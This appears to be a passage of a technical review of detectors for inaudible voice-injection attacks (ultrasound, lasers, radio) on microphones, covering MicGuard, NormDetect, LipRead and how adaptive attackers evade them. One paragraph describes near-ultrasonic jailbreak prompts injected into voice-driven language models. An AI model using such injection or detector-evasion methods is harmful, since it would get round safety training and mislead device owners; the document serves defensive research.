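When the detector stores only quiet speech, the attack stands out, but genuine speech recorded beside a fan scores even higher. Storing the fan recording as well removes that false alarm, but it also cuts the gap between the attack and quiet speech from 2.5 to 0.5. Adding more ordinary audio to a normal-only detector can therefore make it miss more attacks, even if every added recording is genuine.

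Better features would ease the conflict. Stored patterns that each cover several syllables could distinguish a fan's rumble from low-frequency energy that rises and falls with the voice, which patterns of single moments could not do.

NormDetect's average AUC of 99.48% and EER of 2.23% are strong results over an unusually wide range of hardware. They suggest that attacks usually disturb enough of the spectrum for reconstruction error to reveal them. Detection could still be much weaker on some devices. If the AUC is a simple average over the 24 devices, one device could have scored as low as 87.5% while the other 23 scored 100%.

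A newer detector for anomalous sounds, *MemNMF* (2026), restricts reconstruction differently. It works on LPC spectra, where LPC stands for linear predictive coding, a method that summarises a spectrum as a smooth outline. Its memory starts from a set of building blocks found by non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF). The network may add a few of these blocks together in varying amounts but can't subtract any:

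$$\hat{x} = a_1 w_1 + a_2 w_2 + \cdots, \qquad a_k \ge 0, \text{ with most } a_k \text{ at or near zero}.$$

A single speech block can then represent the same sound at any loudness, so (0, 4), (0, 6) and (0, 8) don't have to be stored separately. But mixing blocks also creates a new way for an attack to pass. In the toy example, six times the speech block (0, 1) plus three times the fan block (1, 0) reproduces the attack exactly. The smooth outline could show a broad loss of high frequencies but would blur the fine disorder that MicGuard is designed to detect.

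### From an entropy map to a suspicion score

MicGuard checks recordings without reconstructing them. It first looks for a folded carrier and rejects the recording if it finds one. Otherwise, it calculates an entropy map, which shows how disordered each patch of the spectrogram is, and measures how far that map is from those of ordinary speech.

WideResNet50, the image network, converts the map into features. Early layers of such a network tend to respond to fine texture and later ones to larger shapes, so Liu and colleagues take outputs from four depths, enlarge them to a common size and stack them.

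A further network then adapts these features to audio, using a method called deep support vector data description (Deep SVDD). If $z_i$ is the stack of features from training clip $i$, the network learns a mapping $\Phi$ that brings the clips as close as possible to a central point $c$. Training minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert \Phi(z_i) - c\rVert^2 + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\Theta\rVert^2,$$

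where $\Theta$ stands for the network's weights and $\lambda$ controls a penalty on large ones. Ordinary audio ends up in a tight ball around $c$. Attacks play no part in the training, and the hope is that they land outside.

The formula doesn't guarantee this. A network that sent every input to $c$ would make the first term zero, but it would send attacks there too, so designers have to rule out that solution in some other way. In MicGuard, the adaptation reduced the share of attacks missed from 7.11% to 0.60% and the share of ordinary recordings rejected from 6.87% to 0.90%.

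The adapted features of all the training clips form what Liu and colleagues call a memory bank. They summarise it with a multivariate Gaussian distribution, a bell curve in many dimensions, which has an average $\mu$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The matrix records how much each feature varies and which features vary together. For a new recording with features $t$, the suspicion score is the Mahalanobis distance:

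$$D = \sqrt{(t-\mu)^T\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(t-\mu)}.$$

Mahalanobis distance measures how far a recording is from the average, relative to normal variation. Suppose two features each have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and usually rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.9. A recording at (2, 2) has a Mahalanobis distance of 2.1 because it follows the usual pattern. A recording at (2, −2) is the same straight-line distance from the average, but its Mahalanobis distance is 8.9 because one feature is high while the other is low.

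Liu and colleagues chose the Gaussian to reduce the influence of occasional noisy clips in the training data. It works best if ordinary audio forms a single cluster. If it formed two, centred at −5 and 5 on some feature, the average would be 0, and a recording at 0 would get the lowest possible score although it resembles neither cluster. Comparing each new recording with its nearest neighbours in the memory bank would avoid that error, but the device would have to store and search the bank.

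### How MicGuard performed

The training data were 2,438 clips from LibriSpeech, a public collection of English audiobook recordings. None were recorded on the test devices, which were six phones, two tablets, four recorders and four small microphone sensors. Twenty volunteers spoke commands to all 16 devices, producing 31,844 ordinary recordings. The 333,655 attack recordings include laser and electromagnetic attacks as well as ultrasonic ones.

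In a quiet office, with the attack equipment 15 cm away, MicGuard's average AUC was 98.8%. Liu and colleagues list results for every device, and for ultrasonic attacks alone the AUC ranged from 97.86% on an iPad to 99.64% on a Huawei P10. The Huawei and a Xiaomi phone have identical figures in three consecutive columns, which may be a copying error. More powerful attacks were not clearly easier or harder to detect. The MicGuard and NormDetect teams used different devices, recordings and kinds of attack, so MicGuard's slightly lower average doesn't make it the worse detector.

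Liu and colleagues treat genuine audio as the positive class, so a "false positive" for MicGuard is an attack that the system accepts, called a missed attack here. In much other work on detection, a false positive is a false alarm, so comparing MicGuard's error rates with those of other detectors means checking how each one defines the term.

At a missed-attack rate of 0.60% and a false-alarm rate of 0.90%, MicGuard would have accepted about 2,000 attacks and rejected about 290 ordinary recordings. Each volunteer contributed about 1,600 recordings, so if all the false alarms came from one person, MicGuard would have rejected 18% of that person's commands. With only 20 volunteers, the overall rate is weak evidence of how many people in the wider population would have their commands rejected that often.

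Some of the figures are hard to reconcile. Even a detector with those two error rates that gave only yes-or-no answers would have an AUC of 99.25%, which is higher than the reported average. In another experiment, Liu and colleagues varied the distance up to 60 cm and the angle up to 45 degrees, raising the power when needed to keep the attack working. MicGuard missed at most 0.22% of ultrasonic attacks at any position, well below 0.60%. The experiments may have used different recordings or thresholds.

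Accuracy improved only modestly once the researchers used more than 70% of the training clips, or about 1,700. That supports the idea that ordinary speech has a small set of patterns, at least in an entropy map. More audiobook readings probably wouldn't help with sounds that audiobooks lack, such as a television in the background.

When the injected commands were in Chinese, MicGuard's AUC fell slightly, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the English training data. They describe adding Chinese attacks but no ordinary Chinese speech. Genuine Chinese commands would have been a more revealing test, because a detector that flags unfamiliar sound could mistake them for attacks. MicGuard rejected some genuine speech in the noise experiments, which supports this concern.

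The two teams disagree about whether NormDetect needs recordings from the device it will protect. Liu and colleagues list it among the systems that do, whereas Li and colleagues describe a universal model that doesn't rely on samples from specific devices. If Liu and colleagues are right, a manufacturer would have to record ordinary speech on each new device model, but wouldn't have to record attacks.

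### Entropy maps against spectrograms

Liu and colleagues also ran the detector with other inputs in place of the entropy map, including separate spectrograms of magnitude and phase.

| Input | Attacks missed | Ordinary recordings rejected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw waveform | 25.89% | 31.92% | 73.58% |
| Phase spectrogram | 24.70% | 31.47% | 74.71% |
| Magnitude spectrogram | 23.03% | 31.60% | 76.22% |
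| Entropy map | 0.60% | 0.90% | 99.37% |

The baseline for accuracy here is 91.3%, rather than the usual 50%, because attacks made up that share of the test recordings. A program that called everything an attack would match it while blocking every genuine command. The separate error rates for attacks and ordinary speech are more informative. With a magnitude spectrogram, the detector caught about three-quarters of attacks but rejected nearly a third of ordinary speech.

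Liu and colleagues conclude that conventional inputs fail to capture what the attacks have in common. Another likely reason is that the entropy map hides differences between ordinary microphones. To calculate the entropy of a patch, the software divides the power $P_i$ in each cell by the total for the patch:

$$p_i = \frac{P_i}{\sum_j P_j}, \qquad \text{entropy} = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i.$$

If a microphone multiplies all the powers in a patch by the same factor, every $p_i$ stays the same, and so does the entropy. MicGuard's spectrogram has rows 31.25 Hz apart, so a patch four rows tall covers only 125 Hz. Most microphones respond fairly evenly over such a narrow range, even if their response at 200 Hz is very different from their response at 6 kHz. A magnitude spectrogram keeps those large differences, so a normal-only detector trained on audiobooks could easily mistake a phone's normal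 frequency response for a sign of an attack.

This explanation fits the high rejection rates, but the experiment didn't test it directly. The waveform, phase and magnitude inputs contain very different information, yet all three performed about equally badly, so the cause may be elsewhere in the system, such as an image network that suits none of them. NormDetect achieved an AUC above 99% using features of the spectrum, which also suggests that spectrograms aren't a poor input for every normal-only detector. The comparison is better evidence about which input suits MicGuard than about normal-only detectors in general.

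Because the entropy map ignores level, it discards some evidence of attacks along with the differences between microphones. A faint hiss has the same entropy as a loud one, and a steady loss above 4 kHz doesn't change the map unless it lowers the speech there to the level of the noise.

### When ordinary audio changes

A detector trained only on ordinary audio can become outdated when that audio changes. A software update might change how a phone suppresses noise, or its owner might buy a headset that distorts speech in a new way. Han and colleagues call this a normality shift and warn that it can cause many false alarms and missed attacks. Such changes can also affect supervised detectors, but a normal-only detector flags any departure from its training data as suspicious.

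Han and colleagues built a system called OWAD to deal with these shifts. It adjusts the detector's scores to reflect its confidence more accurately, then runs a statistical test of whether recent scores follow the same distribution as older ones. If they don't, it selects the few recent examples that best account for the change. A person has to label these, because the scores alone can't show whether normal behaviour has changed or attacks have begun. OWAD then updates the detector with the examples labelled normal, while limiting changes to the weights that matter most for what it has already learned.

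OWAD was tested on security data such as network traffic and system logs. A phone maker could borrow its statistical test fairly easily, since the test needs only suspicion scores. The test could show that an update had made ordinary commands look stranger. Labelling would be more awkward, because somebody would have to listen to recordings from people's homes or ask the phones' owners whether they had spoken.

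The detector also has to finish before the device acts. In *SUAD*, Liu and colleagues object that detectors such as MicGuard may alert the user only after the attack has succeeded. A manufacturer can prevent this by making the phone hold each command until the check is complete. An attack that MicGuard detects then never runs, but the owner waits about a quarter of a second longer for a reply.

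## Attacks and devices the detector has not met

A normal-only detector needs no examples of attacks, but like any other detector it will meet some that its designers never studied. An attack can be unseen in several ways. A new phone changes how the recording sounds but leaves the attack as it was, whereas a laser can deliver a command with no ultrasound at all. The square law and the measurements described earlier suggest what each change should do to the acoustic traces:

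| What is new | Should persist | May change or disappear |
|---|---|---|
| Microphone | By-product of squaring | Low-frequency energy, if the device filters it out; folded carrier; loss above 4 kHz |
| Voice or command | All traces | Correlation with the voice, if the command is very short |
| Carrier or power | By-product of squaring | Position of the carrier line; loss above 4 kHz |
| Path | Low-frequency by-product | Strength and timing of high frequencies |
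| Signal design | Some by-product | Its shape and strength; the lopsided waveform |
| Physical cause | Disorder, perhaps | Any of the others |

These are predictions, and researchers have tested some of them much more thoroughly than others.

### A new microphone, voice or command

In the square-law model, the by-product has the same strength relative to the command in every microphone. A detector developed on one phone should therefore work on another if both phones record low frequencies equally well. The replication of LipRead in *A Portable and Stealthy Inaudible Voice Attack Based on Acoustic Metamaterials* suggests that this condition is important. Success rates were above 90% on five phones (a Galaxy S7, a nova 7 SE and three iPhones from the 12 and 13 series) but below 63.3% on an iPhone 14 Pro, a Redmi K50 Ultra, a Pixel 2 and a Pixel 3.

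Each phone had only 30 trials, but chance is unlikely to explain the gap. A score below 63.3% means at most 18 successes, which is compatible with a true rate as high as about 77%. A score above 90% means at least 28 successes, which is compatible with a true rate as low as about 78%. The Galaxy S7 is also closely related to the Samsung S6 phones that Roy and colleagues used in developing LipRead.

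The replication doesn't show why the other four phones did badly. It gives one success rate per phone, with no separate figure for false alarms, and doesn't report whether the researchers refitted LipRead's ellipsoid. If they kept the original ellipsoid, a phone with a steeper low-frequency filter would shift every recording relative to it, even if attacks and real speech still differed. Refitting might then fix the problem, but it couldn't help if the filter had removed the traces altogether.

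In *MicGuard*, Liu and colleagues found much less variation between devices. The AUC was at least 97.3% on each of their 16 devices, none of which had contributed to the training data. The lowest AUC was for the ADMP401, a bare microphone sensor that occasionally produced loud noises and garbled audio. But a per-device AUC is a less strict measure than a success rate at a fixed threshold, because it doesn't show whether one threshold would suit every phone. MicGuard's low overall error rates suggest that one would, but only if the researchers used the same threshold for every device.

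New voices and commands should cause less trouble, because the microphone squares whatever speech it receives. MicGuard's average AUC was 98.94% across English commands, speeches and dialogue, Chinese commands, and artificial noise, and above 99% for the noise alone. LipRead would probably miss injected noise, because it measures how low-frequency energy follows a voice, and noise contains no voice.

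### More power and a longer range

The expression $1 + 2m + m^2$ includes neither the carrier frequency nor the loudness, so changing them should not change the by-product's relative strength. A new carrier does move the folded line, and it can also alter the loss above 4 kHz, because speakers and microphones respond differently at each ultrasonic frequency.

MicGuard's results for power fit this prediction. Its AUC for ultrasonic attacks, averaged over the 16 devices, was 99.0% at the lowest power and 98.8% at five times that power. There is less evidence on carriers, because Liu and colleagues pooled the results from the three they used, and the Zhejiang classifier was tested only with a 25 kHz carrier, which is within the range of its training data.

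MetaAttack, described in the metamaterials paper, is a more demanding case because of its range. It uses an acoustic metamaterial, a structure whose shape controls how sound passes through it, to strengthen the ultrasound from a small portable device and suppress the audible noise that would give the attack away. The average range across 12 target devices was 8.85 metres, compared with 2.72 metres for the speakers alone, and the success rate was 76%. The attack still reached 4.1 metres when the target phone was in the pocket of someone walking briskly. Walls, windows and curtains weaken it considerably.

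The signal is ordinary amplitude modulation, so the $m^2$ by-product should still be there. But a command from that far away may be faint when it arrives, and its by-product even fainter. Suppose the low-frequency noise in a room is 10 dB weaker than the recorded command. The 5 Hz by-product in the earlier example is 14 dB weaker than the command, so it would be 4 dB weaker than the noise. Its correlation with the squared envelope of the voice would fall from 1 to about 0.53, which is usable in a long recording but unreliable in a short one.

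Liu and colleagues suggest that distance also helps a detector. As an attack loses energy over distance, it loses some of its highest frequencies, and they argue that the resulting spectrum looks unlike normal speech. But they tested ultrasound only up to 60 cm, and MetaAttack reached nearly 15 times as far. At that range, the attack might look a lot like someone talking in the next room, because both would be faint and weak in high frequencies.

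The MetaAttack team's own replication of LipRead doesn't settle the question, because it compares phones with one another but gives no results for different distances or for the speakers with and without the metamaterial.

### Through a table

SUAD sends ultrasound through a tabletop from a transmitter fixed underneath. Liu and colleagues measured how far away a phone could be before half of the commands failed. The distance ranged from 113 cm on fibreboard to 158 cm on wood, with glass, steel and plastic in between. Objects on the table, which block an attack through the air, made little difference.

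A solid plate distorts the signal in a way that air does not. Different frequencies travel through it at different speeds, an effect called dispersion. In the approximation that Liu and colleagues use, the speed rises with the square root of the frequency. Each frequency in the command travels as two components, one on either side of the carrier, and dispersion shifts them out of step with it. For a sound of frequency $g$ on a carrier $f$ that crosses a distance $L$ at speed $v$, the recovered strength is multiplied by roughly

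$$\cos\!\left(\frac{\pi L g^2}{4 v f}\right).$$

In a model of one metre of table, with a 21 kHz carrier and an assumed speed of 1,000 metres per second, a 200 Hz sound comes through almost unchanged, a 4 kHz sound loses about 17% of its strength, and a sound near 6.5 kHz disappears. The real losses would be different because the model ignores reflections from the table's edges and the attack corrects for some of the dispersion, but they should mostly affect high frequencies.

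The 5 Hz by-product should still appear in the recording, which helps a detector that relies on the lowest frequencies. It comes from components only a few hertz apart, which stay almost perfectly in step as they travel. However, a phone on a table also picks up knocks and footsteps, which could mask it. A detector that expects a particular loss of high frequencies might do worse, because the pattern of loss depends on the material, its thickness and the distance.

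Liu and colleagues note that the carrier can leave a straight line in the spectrogram, although a 21 kHz line would not appear in the 16 kHz audio that speech recognisers use. They then tested a way of jamming the attack instead of testing a detector, so these predictions remain untested.

### Ordinary loudspeakers

Near-ultrasound, at roughly 16 to 22 kHz, is too high for most adults to hear but low enough for many ordinary loudspeakers to play. Xia, Chen and Xu (2023), in *Near-Ultrasound Inaudible Trojan (Nuit)*, used it to attack microphones through loudspeakers that the victim already owns. The attacker can be anywhere, because the signal can arrive inside an audio file. What matters is the distance between the loudspeaker and the microphone. A Samsung television could command an Echo Dot from 3.5 metres and an iPhone XR from 35 cm, while an iPhone XR's own loudspeaker reached the Echo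 Dot from only 6 cm. (At these distances, at least 80% of attempts succeeded.)

The same researchers proposed a detector that needs no training. It exploits the fact that near-ultrasound lies below 24 kHz, so a 48 kHz recording can contain both the carrier and the speech it produced. Let $s_b$ be the recorded speech and $s_p$ the part of the recording above 16 kHz. For each window of length $T$, the detector calculates

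$$R = \frac{1}{T}\int s_b(t)\,s_p^2(t)\,dt.$$

Squaring $s_p$ in software repeats what the microphone did to the original sound. In an attack, the result therefore contains a copy of the recorded speech and closely matches it, whereas there is no reason to expect a match in ordinary speech.

The detector made no mistakes on 300 recordings, 200 of them attacks and 100 spoken by a person. By the $3/n$ rule, its true rate of missed attacks could still be as high as 1.5%, and its false-alarm rate as high as 3%. All the recordings were made for one phone model, the iPhone XR. The method needs a nonlinear microphone and a filter that lets near-ultrasound through. The researchers thought one model was enough because all microphones are nonlinear, but the filters vary between devices. The iPhone XR is one of the few devices on which the MicGuard team saw a leaked ultrasonic carrier, so it may have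 been an unusually favourable choice.

*Sirens' Whisper* describes near-ultrasonic attacks on language models that accept spoken input. The injected speech is a jailbreak, a prompt intended to make a model answer requests that its developers trained it to refuse. In tests at distances from 1 to 4 metres, the share of harmful prompts that the model did not refuse barely changed, from 0.78 to 0.76.

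The researchers also examined spectrograms from three recording devices. A Redmi Note 12 phone kept the near-ultrasonic energy, so a correlation check could in principle work there. An iPhone 14 Pro and a HIKVISION microphone filtered it out, so the check would have nothing to compare the speech with. The filtering did not protect these two devices, because the microphone turns the ultrasound into speech before the filter acts. The share of prompts that the model did not refuse was 0.78 on both, compared with 0.68 on the Redmi.

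On a device that filters out the carrier, a detector has only the demodulated speech, and here the by-product takes a different form. Sirens' Whisper uses single-sideband modulation, which keeps only one of the two ultrasonic components that plain amplitude modulation produces for each frequency in the speech. With $m = e\cos\varphi$ as before, where $e$ is the envelope of the speech, the two methods leave these signals after squaring, apart from a constant factor:

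$$\text{two sidebands: } 1 + 2m + \tfrac{1}{2}e^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}e^2\cos 2\varphi, \qquad \text{one sideband: } 1 + 2m + e^2.$$

For a command of the same strength, the slow part of the by-product doubles and the part at twice the speech frequency vanishes. The 5 Hz by-product in the earlier example would rise from −14 to −8 dB, making it easier to detect. But a steady tone would no longer have a lopsided waveform, so one of LipRead's three measurements would no longer be useful. A supervised detector that had learned to look for both changes together might misclassify the recording, despite the stronger low-frequency evidence. Sirens' Whisper also adjusts its signal to compensate for distortion along the signal's path, which could change the by-product again.

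Voice interfaces to language models often accept speech lasting up to about a minute, and a long prompt gives a detector much better evidence than a short command if the detector analyzes all of it. A ten-syllable command can show a correlation of 0.3 between low-frequency energy and the voice by chance, but with 250 syllables the typical chance value is about 0.06. Intel's design would not benefit from longer prompts because it checks only the wake word.

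### Lasers and radio waves

Some attacks put speech into a microphone without using sound. A laser aimed at the microphone's opening makes the membrane vibrate as the light varies, and can work from 110 metres away with a clear line of sight. An electromagnetic attack induces a signal in the device's wiring and circuits. In MicGuard's tests, the electromagnetic transmitter was always within 15 cm of the target.

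Laser and radio attacks reveal what a detector has learned, which is useful even to a manufacturer concerned only with ultrasound. When a laser's brightness follows the speech smoothly, the membrane should respond roughly in proportion, so the speech arrives through the linear term with little or no $m^2$ by-product. A radio attack needs some component to distort the signal, because a linear circuit cannot turn radio frequencies into audible ones. If that component follows the square law, the by-product should return.

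Carrier lines follow another pattern. Liu and colleagues saw them with lasers that switched on and off in rapid pulses, but not with smoothly varying lasers or electromagnetic attacks. A detector trained on ultrasound should therefore behave differently depending on what it has learned:

| What the detector learned | Smooth laser | Pulsed laser | Electromagnetic attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrier lines | Misses | Often catches | Misses |
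| By-product of squaring | Probably misses | Probably misses | Probably catches |
| Quirks of an ultrasonic speaker | Misses | Misses | Misses |
| Disorder in the spectrum | Catches | Catches | Catches |

MicGuard performed almost equally well on all three kinds of attack, as expected from a detector of general disorder. Its AUC, averaged over devices and power levels, was 98.8% for ultrasound, 98.7% for lasers and 98.6% for electromagnetic attacks. As predicted, its separate check for carrier lines saved less time when the mixture included electromagnetic attacks, because they leave no such line. The check cut average processing time by 47% on a mixture of ultrasonic and laser attacks, but by only 32% on a mixture of ultrasonic and electromagnetic attacks.

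MicGuard might achieve these even results partly by responding to differences in how the ordinary and attack audio was produced. Volunteers spoke the ordinary commands in front of the devices, whereas the attacks delivered prepared audio. Laser and electromagnetic attacks also bypass the room, so the injected speech picks up none of the usual echoes. Playing the same prepared audio through an ordinary loudspeaker would test whether such differences matter, because MicGuard ought to accept it. Liu and colleagues say that replayed speech can indeed evade the system, but they give no figures.

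The laser and electromagnetic results are also not fully independent of MicGuard's design. The detector never trained on attacks, but its designers chose its entropy measure using plots that included recordings of laser and electromagnetic attacks.

### A warning from fake-speech detection

Detectors of computer-generated speech have a longer record of tests on unfamiliar material, and the results are discouraging. *Rethinking Fake Speech Detection* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that many earlier detectors work well on the collection they were trained on but do no better than random guessing, or even worse, on new synthesis programs, languages or recording conditions. In one case it cites, a classifier trained on English did much worse on Japanese speech made with the same synthesis technique.

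A score below random guessing is a particularly useful warning because it means the detector has learned a cue that indicates the opposite class in the new data. This could also happen with ultrasonic attacks if a detector is trained on phones that tilt demodulated speech toward high frequencies and then tested on phones that tilt it toward low frequencies.

The comparison is limited because the developer of a speech synthesiser can remove a telltale flaw by rewriting the software, while an attacker who uses ultrasound still depends on the microphone's distortion. Detectors of ultrasonic attacks therefore have a more stable trace to look for. They may not have learned it, though, and the single-sideband example shows that even the by-product of squaring can change shape.

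### Holding out whole families

The most direct way to find out what a detector has learned is to withhold an entire family of attacks, meaning those that reach the microphone by a similar route. One reasonable division is ultrasound through air, ultrasound through solids, near-ultrasound from ordinary loudspeakers, lasers, and electromagnetic injection. Researchers would develop the detector using four families, test it on the fifth, and repeat until they had withheld each family once.

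A test that withholds an attack family should keep that family's recordings out of the training data and out of decisions about the detector's input, network and threshold. This matters most for normal-only detectors, which have no attacks in their training data but whose design can still depend heavily on attacks that their designers studied.

The test should also withhold some phones. If every family targets the same phones, the results separate the effects of new hardware and new attacks:

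| | Phone used in development | New phone |
|---|---|---|
| **Known family** | Basic performance | Effect of new hardware |
| **New family** | Effect of a new attack | Both effects together |

The threshold must stay the same in all four cells, because a manufacturer can't choose a new one for an attack it doesn't know about. The results should list missed attacks for each family and phone, and false alarms for each phone. An attack should count only if a speech recogniser can recognise the command, since a garbled command does little harm. The MicGuard team also applied this rule. The ordinary recordings should include the same clips played audibly, so that the detector can't succeed just by recognising playback.

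This test is large but manageable. Five attack families on ten phones, with 300 attacks for each combination, would need 15,000 recordings, or 12.5 hours of audio at three seconds each. If the detector catches all 300 attacks for a combination, that is enough to show a miss rate below 1%. The clips would have to vary enough in voice and wording to count as separate trials.

The main published evaluations meet only parts of this design:

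| Evaluation | New devices | New attack family | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| MicGuard | Yes | Partly | All three families influenced the design |
| NormDetect | Disputed | No | Covers ultrasound only |
| LipRead replication | Yes | Unclear | No false-alarm rate; 30 trials per phone |
| Near-ultrasound correlation check | No | No | One phone model |
| Zhejiang classifier | No | No | One phone model and one carrier in the test |

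Li and colleagues have strong evidence for their detector, NormDetect, across different hardware, but MicGuard's comparison of defences lists it as covering neither laser nor electromagnetic attacks. The NormDetect entry in that comparison also reflects the two teams' disagreement over recordings from each device.

MicGuard comes closest to testing a detector on a family of attacks withheld during development, and its team could run most of that test with existing recordings. They would choose the entropy measure and the threshold using only ultrasonic attacks, then score the laser and electromagnetic recordings without changing anything. Testing attacks through tables and from ordinary loudspeakers would require new recordings.

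## An attacker who knows the detector

An adaptive attacker deliberately changes an ultrasonic attack to find the signals that a particular detector handles worst, whereas a new phone or a wooden table changes the attack by accident. An average error rate does not limit what such an attacker can do. A detector might miss only 1% of the attacks in a fixed collection, but if those misses share a feature, an attacker who discovers it can produce as many such attacks as needed.

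### Four requirements at once

The attacker's signal has to pass the detector, and the speech recogniser has to transcribe it as the intended command. People nearby must not hear it, and it has to survive the trip from the ultrasonic speaker through the room and the microphone. Write $x$ for the transmitted signal and $R_p(x)$ for the recording it leaves after following a physical path $p$. If $D$ is the detector's suspicion score, $\tau$ its threshold, $T$ the recogniser's transcription and $c$ the command, the attacker's problem is

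$$\max_{x \in E}\; \Pr_p\big[D(R_p(x)) < \tau \;\text{ and }\; T(R_p(x)) = c\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad L_f(x) \le H_f \;\text{ for every audible } f.$$

Here $E$ is the set of signals that the attacker's equipment can emit. The probability covers all the paths the sound might take, because the attacker rarely knows exactly where the phone lies or how the room reflects ultrasound. $L_f(x)$ is the sound level that reaches a bystander at frequency $f$, and $H_f$ is the quietest level a person can hear at that frequency.

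The attacker's signal must pass the detector and trigger the command in the same trial, which is harder than doing either alone. A signal that does each in half of its trials might never do both at once. The signal must also stay within the audibility limit, but strong ultrasound distorts inside the attacker's own speaker, which then gives off audible sound. Roy and colleagues found that this leakage was almost 5 dB above the threshold of hearing before they redesigned their transmitter.

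*Inaudible Adversarial Perturbation* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) shows that the physical path is also an obstacle. The attack plays ultrasound while the owner is speaking, and the recogniser transcribes the attacker's command in place of the owner's. The injected sound exploits errors in the recogniser, as an audible adversarial example does, and isn't recognisable speech. Signals designed without a model of the ultrasonic path failed in all 120 trials, while signals designed with one succeeded in all 120. An attacker can build such a model by studying another phone of the same type. Signals made for one phone succeeded less often on four other devices, at rates between 32% and 94%.

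### What the attacker knows

Attackers can know more or less about the detector:

| Knowledge | What the attacker can use |
|---|---|
| None | General experience of ultrasonic attacks |
| Decisions | Whether the device accepts each trial command |
| Scores | The suspicion score of each trial recording |
| Full model | The detector's design, weights and threshold |

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, a study of defences for language models, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) use much the same levels of attacker knowledge but leave out the attacker who knows nothing. They assume the attacker always has ample computing power, because they want to know whether a defence works rather than how long it would delay an attacker.

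Anyone can learn the detector's decisions by buying the phone and observing how the assistant responds to commands. The detector's scores are more useful to an attacker because they show whether a change to the signal helped, even when the detector still rejects it. An attacker with the full model can calculate which small changes to a recording would lower the score most.

Most detection rates reported for ultrasonic attacks assume that the attacker knows nothing about the detector. Tests by Li, Zeng and colleagues show how misleading that assumption can be. They filtered recordings before passing them to the recogniser, to try to remove the injected sound. They then counted how often the attack still replaced the owner's command, both when the attacker ignored the filter and when the attacker took it into account.

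| Frequencies kept | Success, uninformed attacker | Success, informed attacker | Characters wrong in ordinary speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 99.5% | – | 11% |
| 50–5,000 Hz | 95.7% | 97.2% | 19% |
| 50–4,000 Hz | 75.6% | 91.6% | 29% |
| 50–3,000 Hz | 12.5% | 78.9% | 41% |

With the narrowest filter, an informed attacker still succeeded nearly four times out of five, and the recogniser got 41% of the characters in ordinary speech wrong. The filter looks like a strong defence only when it is judged solely against an uninformed attacker.

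### Trying to remove the by-product

An attacker can weaken an acoustic trace so that the recording becomes more like ordinary speech, but the microphone's physics limits how far the trace can shrink. That limit doesn't apply if the attacker instead leaves the trace in place and exploits a mistake in how the classifier weighs it.

Roy and colleagues considered an attacker who tries to cancel the $m^2$ by-product by adding an equal and opposite low-frequency sound. They judged this almost impossible, because the added sound and the ultrasound reach the microphone through different channels, and the attacker knows neither channel precisely.

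The square law shows how fragile cancellation would be. Suppose it works perfectly at one distance, where the by-product has strength 1 and the added sound has strength −1. At twice the distance, the pressure of both sounds halves. The added sound falls to −1/2, but the by-product depends on the square of the ultrasonic pressure, so it falls to 1/4. The remainder is

$$\tfrac{1}{4} - \tfrac{1}{2} = -\tfrac{1}{4},$$

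which is as large as the by-product would have been with no cancellation at all. Still, this obstacle comes from what the attacker doesn't know about the path. It would be weaker for a smart speaker that stays on the same shelf for years than for a phone that moves around.

An attacker could instead bury the by-product in noise, so that the low-frequency energy no longer follows the voice. Roy and colleagues call the result a zero-sum game. In the idealised case where the by-product follows the voice perfectly, adding unrelated noise with $r$ times its power lowers the correlation to $\rho = 1/\sqrt{1+r}$. The total low-frequency power rises by

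$$10\log_{10}(1+r) = -20\log_{10}\rho \ \text{ decibels}.$$

Halving the correlation therefore adds 6 dB of low-frequency energy, and cutting it to a tenth adds 20 dB. LipRead measures both correlation and energy, so an attacker who makes one look more ordinary makes the other look more suspicious.

Roy and colleagues tested this with 4,000 altered attacks, all of which still triggered the correct response. They had added random noise to the command in 3,500 of them and more deliberate distortions in the other 500. They compared these attacks with 450 words spoken by people with various accents and at various volumes. On a plot of correlation against low-frequency power, the attacks and the real words formed separate clusters, but some attacks lay too close to real words, so they added amplitude skew as a third measurement. The finished detector's performance hardly changed when they tested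 it against four kinds of injected noise.

That is an unusually serious effort for this field, but it falls short of the standard just set for image classifiers. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is completely specified. If the defence changes, the attack must account for the change. The 4,000 attempts came before LipRead's third measurement, and the later noise targeted the correlation. Roy and colleagues don't describe a search for signals that would look ordinary by all three measurements together.

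### A command without a voice

Roy and colleagues designed LipRead only for voice commands. The attack by Li, Zeng and colleagues is outside that scope because the sound it injects has few of the harmonics of speech.

Li, Zeng and colleagues rebuilt LipRead from its published description and found that it detected their attack with an accuracy of 45%. When they designed the signal with LipRead's three measurements in mind, accuracy fell to 31%. The correlation LipRead measures was weak even in the version designed without them in mind, and the waveform was nearly symmetrical, as in ordinary speech. The attack therefore got past LipRead without removing the low-frequency energy on which the detector was based, which Li, Zeng and colleagues consider unavoidable.

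These percentages probably mean the share of attacks caught, but they are hard to generalize. No matching figure shows how well the rebuilt detector caught ordinary ultrasonic commands, so the reconstruction may explain part of the failure. The amplitude ratios of ordinary attacks shifted towards 0.3 in this experiment, whereas Roy and colleagues had measured ratios above 1. A microphone with a negative $B$ would produce such a reversal, as would dividing the two amplitudes the other way round. The reversal would put attacks on the wrong side of a boundary drawn for the original phones.

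Li, Zeng and colleagues also don't report how often the signals designed to evade LipRead still changed the owner's command, so the 31% reflects only part of what an attacker must achieve. They had full access to the speech recogniser, an open model called DeepSpeech2. They say their attack is much less general without such access, which someone attacking a commercial assistant would normally lack.

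### Exploiting the classifier

A detector with thousands of inputs has a weakness that LipRead, with three, largely avoids. Suppose a classifier multiplies each of the 4,040 cells of a spectrogram by a weight and adds up the results. If the weights have an average size of 0.01, changing one cell by 0.1 moves the score by only 0.001. But changing every cell by 0.1, each in the direction that lowers suspicion, moves the score by

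$$4{,}040 \times 0.01 \times 0.1 \approx 4.$$

Thousands of small changes to a recording could together easily carry it across the detector's threshold. Neural networks often behave like simple weighted sums when the input changes only slightly, even though they are more complex. The low-frequency by-product could remain clearly visible in such a recording while the changes elsewhere outweighed it.

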